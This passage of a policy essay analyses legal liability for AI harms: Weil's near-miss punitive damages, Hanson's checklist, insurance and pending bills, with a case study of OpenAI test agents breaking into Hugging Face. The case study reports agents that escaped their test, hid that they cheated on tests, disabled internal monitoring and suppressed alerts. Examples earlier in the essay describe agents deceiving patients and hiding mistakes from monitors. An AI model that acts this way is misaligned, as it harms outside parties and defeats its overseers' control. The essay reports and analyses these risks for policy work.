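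Weil's formula corrects this in theory because the court works out N and CT for the particular developer. If near misses become half as likely and catastrophes do not, the award rises to $20 billion, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same. If catastrophes become half as likely, the award falls to $5 billion. Weil acknowledges that if a developer eliminated all its compensable harms, it would owe no punitive damages, however large its uninsurable risk.

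The correction works only if a jury can tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.005% risk. A developer that doubts it could prove the difference in court years later will treat the award as fixed. Its incentives then depend on how much the precautions against small harms overlap with those against large ones.

### How the overlap directs the money

EP and EA in the formula measure this overlap. Economists call such a measure an elasticity. EP is 1 if precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%.

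Suppose half of an AI agent's expected compensable harm comes from misreading invoices and half comes from hiding its mistakes from the people monitoring it. Halving the invoice errors would reduce the uninsurable risk by 5%, because misreading a number has little to do with how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Halving the hidden mistakes would reduce it by 45%. EP is therefore 0.1 for the invoice errors and 0.9 for the hidden mistakes, and EA is 0.5.

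With N at $100 million a year, the formula assigns $10 million of expected punitive damages to invoice errors and $90 million to hidden mistakes. Even if the awards are fixed, halving the hidden mistakes saves the developer $45 million and reduces expected catastrophic harm by the same amount. Halving the invoice errors saves $5 million and reduces that harm by $5 million, so the developer's incentives are right in both cases.

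This result depends on the numbers used here, because the second ratio in the formula divides N between victims without reducing the total. If the overlap were a fifth as large for both kinds of harm, the awards would not change. Halving the hidden mistakes would still save the developer $45 million, but would reduce expected catastrophic harm by only $9 million.

Nobody has measured the overlap for a real AI system. Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do much less to prevent uninsurable ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. He also told AXRP he worries that developers might remove all the failures that could lead to a lawsuit without solving the larger problem. Trout objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. The overlap is probably greatest for AI agents that deceive people or evade monitoring, because the same tendency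 could do far more damage in a more capable system. It looks smaller for engineered diseases, because if a developer catches a user trying to design one, nobody has been harmed and so nobody can sue.

### Strict liability, insurance and other changes

Weil's plan combines punitive damages for near misses with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk by Weil in February 2026.

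Victims of a near miss can collect punitive damages only if the developer is liable. Weil expects liability to be hard to establish under negligence, because courts seldom ask whether a developer should have released a system at all. This is another reason he wants the law to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous.

Weil's proposal could also be limited by the rule that defendants are liable only for kinds of harm they could have foreseen. No developer could foresee that its system would coerce patients into a drug trial, but developers often warn that AI systems may act against their instructions. Weil therefore wants courts to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

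The other rule limits damages for deaths. In almost every state, a victim's estate can recover losses from before the death, and relatives can recover what they themselves lost, but nobody can recover the value of the victim's life to the victim. Applied literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive. Weil doubts judges would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule because it would make N too small for any catastrophe that killed many people.

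Weil also suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Otherwise, the patients in the trial would receive 200 times their losses. But the fund would receive nothing until after a near miss, and by then the research it pays for might come too late.

#### Insurance that grows with capability

Under Weil's insurance requirement, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover accordingly. The developer could release the model if it found an insurer and could afford the premium, or if it had enough capital to cover itself. Like Trout, Weil wants compulsory insurance partly to correct developers' overconfidence. An insurer that took catastrophic risk seriously would make developers pay for it from the day of release, even if their executives were sceptical.

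*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that insurers could also cover liability for near misses. Three of the report's seven authors work for Aioi Nissay Dowa, a Japanese insurer, or its research laboratory. But a near miss in the example costs $10 billion, and Trout expects the market to fail above $500 million. States that ban insurance for punitive damages, such as California, might also have to make an exception.

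Insurance would not solve the problem of the fixed award either. An insurer that pays for near misses wants fewer of them, so it would lower the premium for a developer that kept its agents out of medicine. It would not do so for a developer that protected its model from terrorists, unless it expected courts to take that protection into account.

### Objections and replies

#### Novelty and due process

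American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove after an AI accident. The limit from *State Farm v. Campbell* is another obstacle. At nine times compensation, each patient in the clinical trial could receive $900,000 in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the $20 million per patient that Weil thinks the developer should pay. Trout calls the proposal unprecedented and thinks it may violate the Due Process Clause.

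Weil replies that the main reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone deters too little, and that this can be true even when a developer was neither malicious nor reckless. State courts can drop the requirement. A statute could also answer part of the constitutional objection by warning developers in advance. Weil also points out that criminal law punishes attempted murder more severely than assault, even when the victim's injuries are the same. That comparison only partly supports his argument, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill.

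A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty for exposing the public to an uninsurable risk. Courts would then apply the looser constitutional test that Meta can invoke in New Mexico.

Weil does not expect courts to adopt his plan. He told AXRP that courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler formula for punitive damages, even though those two are far better known than he is. Legislatures seem no more likely to adopt Weil's plan, since most of their changes to tort law have limited liability. He hopes they will become more willing if politicians start to consider banning the most powerful models, because making developers pay for their risks would then look moderate.

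#### Guessing tiny probabilities

To estimate N, Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test how likely the system is to be capable of it and how likely it would be to do it if it were capable. If those probabilities were 2% and 0.5%, the chance of that catastrophe would be 0.01%. Adding these chances together would give a minimum for N, since evaluators would not think of every possibility.

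The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it trained or deployed the system. Weil says evaluators may use the near miss to decide which catastrophes to study, but not to change the estimated probabilities of those catastrophes. But when he answers critics, he says juries will be better informed than regulators because the failure reveals how risky the system was. The two statements are compatible only if the failure shows what a careful developer would already have found. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived 100 patients may struggle to separate what the failure revealed from what a careful developer would have known beforehand.

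Trout expects the courts' estimates to be improvised and highly variable. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk's size, and that juries only need to avoid systematic bias. But estimates of tiny probabilities tend to be wrong by some multiple, and errors of that kind do not cancel out when awards are averaged. If the right award is $10 billion and a jury is equally likely to set the probability ten times too low or ten times too high, the award will be either $1 billion or $100 billion. The average is $50.5 billion, about five times the right amount.

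Trout adds that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions. This is a serious problem because a developer pays for precautions every year but pays its trial lawyers only after a near miss. Suppose an extra $500 million spent on lawyers would halve an expected award of $10 billion. If the annual chance of a near miss is 1%, the extra lawyers cost an average of $5 million a year and save $50 million. Few safety measures could match that return. Trout's proposed fee, collected before each training run, would be harder to avoid this way, though developers would no doubt hire lawyers to contest it too.

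#### Catastrophes without warning

If an AI system can hide its intentions until it is able to cause a catastrophe, there may be no near miss to punish. Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method does not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents first.

He argues that near misses do not have to happen for the proposal to work, as long as developers expect that they might. A system whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial may not try to avoid being caught afterwards, and another may try to escape human control and fail. A developer cannot be sure in advance which kind of system it has built, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. This reply is reasonable when near misses are fairly likely. If a near miss were no more likely than the catastrophe itself, the award in the example would have to be $1 trillion, which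 no developer could pay.

#### Harm from racing

Weil gives the example of Meta publishing the weights of a powerful model. Chinese developers learn from it and start to catch up, so OpenAI hurries and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would hold it liable for what OpenAI did. If the extra haste raised the expected uninsurable harm from OpenAI's system from $100 million to $150 million a year, then under Weil's formula, OpenAI would pay for the increase and Meta would pay nothing. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open-weight models directly.

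Strong liability in one country could also lead developers to move abroad, beyond the reach of that country's courts unless governments agreed by treaty to enforce each other's judgments. Liability would have little effect on a government that had nationalised its AI developers, because governments can refuse to let people sue them and officials care more about politics than damages.

#### Hiding near misses

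A developer that faces a $10 billion award has a strong reason to hide a near miss, and the $1 million maximum penalty under California's S.B. 53 would hardly change that. If half of all near misses stayed secret, the right award for each one that came to light would double to $20 billion, which would give developers even more reason to hide them.

Weil's plan has some protection against this. A near miss counts only if it harms someone, and people usually know when they have been hurt. However, patients who fell ill in a drug trial might not learn that an AI system had deceived them. N also depends on what the developer should have known, so if the courts applied that rule well, a developer could not reduce the award by refusing to test for dangerous behaviour. That would remove one of the main reasons for remaining ignorant.

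The proposed safety fund could encourage confidential settlements. If half of each patient's $20 million award goes to the fund, the patient gains $10 million by winning in court and the developer loses $20 million. A confidential settlement of $15 million would leave both better off, and the fund would get nothing. Compulsory insurance might not prevent this. Trout cites cases in which insurers encouraged policyholders to hide information.

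### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson published a related idea in *Foom Liability* (2023), before Weil's article. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson was less worried about this than many others were, and wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger was real and little harm if it was not. He reasoned that such a scenario requires many separate things to go wrong, so accidents in which only some of them go wrong should be much more common.

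Hanson would make developers strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and raise the damages according to how many of eight conditions had contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
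- It stole other people's property.

The total damages are (M + H) × F^K, where H is the victims' loss, K is the number of conditions that apply, and M and F are numbers that the legislature would choose. The clinical trial did $10 million of harm and arguably meets three conditions, because the system was an agent, had wide abilities and deceived people. If M were $1 million and F were 3, the developer would owe $11 million × 3^3, or $297 million. If F were 10, it would owe $11 billion.

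A jury could answer eight questions about what happened more easily than it could estimate a 0.01% risk. The checklist also gives developers a clear reason to take some precautions. If F is 3, an owner that monitored its system properly would owe a third as much as one that did not. Because M is greater than zero, the formula also produces damages even when almost nobody is hurt, whereas Weil's punitive damages shrink with the victims' losses.

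Weil told AXRP that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary to him. It gives every condition the same weight, and many are matters of degree. A system can be "sorta kinda self-improving", as he put it, and with F at 10 the jury's answer to that question would change the damages tenfold. He would prefer a rough estimate of the actual risk to a precise score for something loosely related to it. But he would welcome a formula that juries could apply more easily than his own, and a legislature could write one into law.

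Both proposals depend on developers being able to pay damages. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, recommends that the most ambitious developers insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. Its author at first thought Hanson's rules would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to consider them modestly better than any ban or pause governments were likely to adopt.

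### Bills that adopt part of the plan

Weil has helped draft bills in Rhode Island and New York, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. The first Rhode Island bills would have made developers liable for harm their AI systems caused to non-users (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025). A Senate committee set the Senate version aside for further study in March 2025 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025).

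Four representatives introduced a new version in February 2026, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*. It would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when an AI system does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. This liability would not apply if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it by negligence. The developer would also have a complete defence if the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job.

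The bill would make the developer liable in the clinical trial example, since a person who coerced patients into a drug trial would be liable. But the developer would owe only the $10 million in compensation. The bill does not expand punitive damages or require insurance, so the developer would still pay nothing for the $2 billion of uninsurable risk.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposes even this much. In testimony for the group, Gilrein (2026) argued that no established human standard of care exists for a model that can do almost anything, and that developers would face open-ended liability. The first argument is fair for tasks that no human performs, but weaker for tasks such as recruiting patients or driving, where courts already know what to expect of people.

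Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to broad strict liability for a different reason. Many people already have insurance that covers their injuries. If developers must insure against the same injuries and pass on the cost, people pay twice, and the extra safety may not be worth the price. The objection is strongest for ordinary accidents. It is weaker against charging developers for uninsurable risks, because nobody has a policy that would pay for such a large catastrophe.

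The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, adopts Weil's idea that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous but does not cover near misses. Strict liability would apply only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Developers that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The Act does not require insurance, so after a $1 trillion catastrophe a company with Anthropic's cash could pay about 13% of the damage. After a near miss that killed 40 people, the company would owe nothing under the Act, though victims' families could still sue under existing law.

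Other states have moved away from liability. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill centred on liability, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, S.B. 53, focuses on transparency instead, and its sponsor told NBC News that the change was deliberate (Schwarcz and Wolff). Illinois's S.B. 3444 would go further by limiting liability. Tech Newsday reports that the limits would also apply when someone used AI to develop a biological or nuclear weapon.

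## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in did more harm than most identity misuse does, but far less than a catastrophe would. It is probably the closest real example of the near misses that Weil wants to punish, because the agents escaped OpenAI's controls and tried to hide some of what they had done.

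### The attack and its victims

OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to measure how well its models could hack. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told senators that about 1,200 of the agents joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). They then spent days trying to conceal that they had cheated on their tests. OpenAI had told them to hack, but only inside the test. According to KQED, OpenAI explained that the agents thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers.

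Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and July 13, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California alleges that OpenAI's agents had other victims. In May and June, the agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. The state also alleges that they attacked foreign government databases that hold health information.

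Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate of the loss. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and secure its systems, and its customers may have spent money checking theirs.

### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state had begun investigating after the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure tests and constant oversight. It also argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, the theory that Jane Doe used against xAI.

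Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of the models it was testing and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. Testers can have a good reason to leave safeguards out, because they want to know the most a model could do. The harm came from an attempt to measure a danger, which is itself a precaution. Liability for such harm could lead developers to isolate their tests better, but it could also lead them to run fewer tests.

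The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, give up profits from the practices and pay up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. It does not ask for damages for Hugging Face, but an order to end a nuisance can still be expensive. Paint companies settled for $305 million in 2019 after a California appeals court upheld an order making them pay to remove lead paint from older homes. A similar order might require OpenAI to spend money directly on precaution, by isolating and monitoring its agents, but the judge would have to decide which precautions were worth having.

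OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a weak defence if a court applies the usual test for negligence. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few tugboats had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards already matter in court because judges consider what was reasonable as well as what was common.

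A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu.

### Pricing the break-in

Suppose that four break-ins like this one happen each year, each costing its victim $5 million, and that OpenAI's testing also carries a 0.01% chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. Better isolation and monitoring would cost $50 million a year and halve both risks. This would reduce expected harm by $60 million a year, which is more than the precautions cost, so OpenAI should buy them. The table shows whether OpenAI would do so if it were certain to pay damages after every break-in.

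| How the law sets the payment | Payment per break-in | OpenAI's yearly saving from the safeguard | Does OpenAI buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victim | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $2,500 for each of 700 agents | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | No |
| $2,500 for each of 17,600 actions | $44 million | $88 million | Yes |
| Compensation plus near-miss damages | $30 million | $60 million | Yes |

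#### Compensatory damages

Compensation is too low here because it leaves out the risk of catastrophe, and it may also leave out part of the ordinary harm. Courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses caused by the carelessness of someone they had no dealings with. In 2019, California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. A company that spent $100,000 checking its systems after the Hugging Face attack could be denied compensation for the same reason.

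Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. In economic terms, that is right for precautions that cost OpenAI less than they cost potential victims, but some precautions cost the victims less. Liu describes an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A rule that compensated victims who had kept their default passwords would give potential victims less reason to change them.

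#### Penalties per violation

With per-violation penalties, the result depends on what counts as a violation, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta. OpenAI has too little reason to buy the safeguard if each agent counts as a violation, and too much if each action does, because it would then be willing to pay up to $88 million a year for a safeguard worth $60 million. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. A more skilled model might do the same damage in 1,000 actions, which would reduce the maximum penalty from $44 million to $2.5 million.

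A court could count misleading statements instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a court counted one misleading statement by OpenAI as a separate violation for each of California's roughly 39 million residents, the maximum penalty would be $97.5 billion, an amount unrelated to what the agents did to Hugging Face.

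#### Near-miss damages

The near-miss award in the table is $25 million, the $100 million of expected annual catastrophic harm divided by four break-ins a year. If such break-ins happened only once in ten years, each award would have to be $1 billion. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents harmed outsiders, the right award for each would be fairly small, and OpenAI could pay it.

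The size of the catastrophic risk is much harder to establish. California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A jury could reasonably take "meaningful" to mean a 0.1% chance or a 10% chance, and the second figure would make the award 100 times as large.

Weil's proposal would also miss some of the most worrying incidents, because nobody can sue over an incident unless it harms someone outside the company. California alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Agents that can control their developer's computers might be able to switch off its safeguards.

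#### Incidents that nobody traces

The table's figures all assume that OpenAI pays every time. Hugging Face had the skill to detect the attack, but the volunteers who run a small wiki might never learn whose agents had edited it. Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many incidents never become public. If OpenAI paid after only one break-in in ten, damages for a $5 million loss would have to be $50 million just to cover the ordinary harm.

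### What OpenAI changed before any judgment

OpenAI took several precautions between August and November 2026:

- It said in August that it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
- It strengthened its safeguards and monitoring, and published a report on the incident.
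- It created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals, Boone reports.

No court had ordered any of this, and the August changes came before either lawsuit. But officials were already involved. On August 3, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it needed investors' trust, and it had its own reasons to want agents that stayed in the environments it assigned them.

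All these pressures favored the same decision, so its timing doesn't show how much expected liability contributed, but the cost of the precautions gives some indication. For a company of Anthropic's size, delaying a successful model by a week could cost about $130 million in revenue, three times the penalty for all 17,600 actions. If slowing down cost OpenAI a similar amount, a penalty the size of the one for those actions would not explain the decision, although fear of a penalty like New Mexico's might.

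The period before the attack is more informative. OpenAI already faced possible lawsuits for negligence or misleading statements, and it had a reputation to protect. If California's allegations are true, these incentives did not lead it to secure its tests or monitor them properly. Researchers could learn more by comparing OpenAI with other developers, since several have disclosed that their models hacked outside systems. If developers that nobody sued improved their containment as much as OpenAI did, the lawsuits probably had little effect.

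The suit may also affect what developers disclose. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Bonta cited that admission against the company a month later. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. Ramakrishnan expects companies facing liability to withhold information, although OpenAI did publish some damaging findings while the state was investigating it.

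### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Liability has an advantage when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, because the companies can then choose the cheapest precautions. It also usually costs less to administer, since courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check everyone. Regulation has an advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause or could escape being sued for it.

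OpenAI could easily pay for Hugging Face's losses, which favours liability. It also knew far more about its agents than any regulator did, but this advantage was limited because it did not know that they were attacking another company. Victims may be unable to trace an attack, which favours regulation. Liability usually saves administrative costs, but that saving is doubtful here because there are only a handful of frontier developers to inspect and California's lawsuit could last for years.

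For a catastrophe, the developer's inability to pay is the most important condition, and it strongly favours regulation. Shavell thought that many serious risks need both regulation and liability. In a second 1984 article, he showed that the minimum standard set by regulation can be lower when liability also applies, because liability gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

The same disagreement appears in the debate about AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. They think tort law handles very large harms poorly, may change too slowly to keep up with AI, and may not restrain developers who ignore the risk of being sued. They also suggest the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model.

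Weil replies that liability should be central. For very large harms, he proposes near-miss damages. He agrees that lawsuits may be too slow, and wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, because developers respond to the liability they expect. In his view, regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but bad at making companies look for new ones. He rejects the Price-Anderson model because nobody can write rules that would make very capable AI safe, whereas nuclear engineers can write such rules for reactors. He therefore thinks developers should keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

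The Hugging Face break-in eases the worry that a catastrophe might come without smaller accidents first, at least for agents that escape their tests. But it also shows the value of regulation, because isolating and monitoring a test are known precautions, and an inspector might have found the weaknesses before July. Ramakrishnan now calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. No American court or legislature has adopted near-miss damages, so inspection is the more realistic way to address the catastrophic part of the risk.

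### The bills that followed

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in autumn 2026 (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. People who run agents would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage.

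The rule for developers is close to negligence, so a court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. Murphy said that the criminal penalties could send executives to prison. Unlike damages, that threat would matter even to an executive who expected to leave before the company paid. But it would also give executives a stronger reason to hide an incident.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws often require proof of human intent, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He recommended strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, since nobody was hurt and a site that hosts AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

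Two other bills would make private suits easier. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Hawley's office. That may not help Hugging Face either, because the agents ran on experimental models and product liability normally applies to things a company has sold or supplied. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is aimed more directly at victims like Hugging Face, because it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

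According to Rep. Lieu's office, a House "kill switch" bill from July would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights. This regulation would also make liability work better, because the records would help victims prove their claims.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company of Anthropic's size could lose that much by delaying a successful model for less than two hours. A small fine can be enough when compliance is cheap, as writing a report is. But if the report raised the chance of a $44 million penalty by ten percentage points, it would add $4.4 million to the developer's expected liability, more than four times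 the maximum fine for a first failure to report.

In a July 2024 letter about S.B. 1047, Anthropic asked California's legislature to remove most of the penalties that could apply before any harm, and to hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. Under this proposal, courts would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Such a rule would not increase what OpenAI might owe for the Hugging Face break-in, because no catastrophe occurred.
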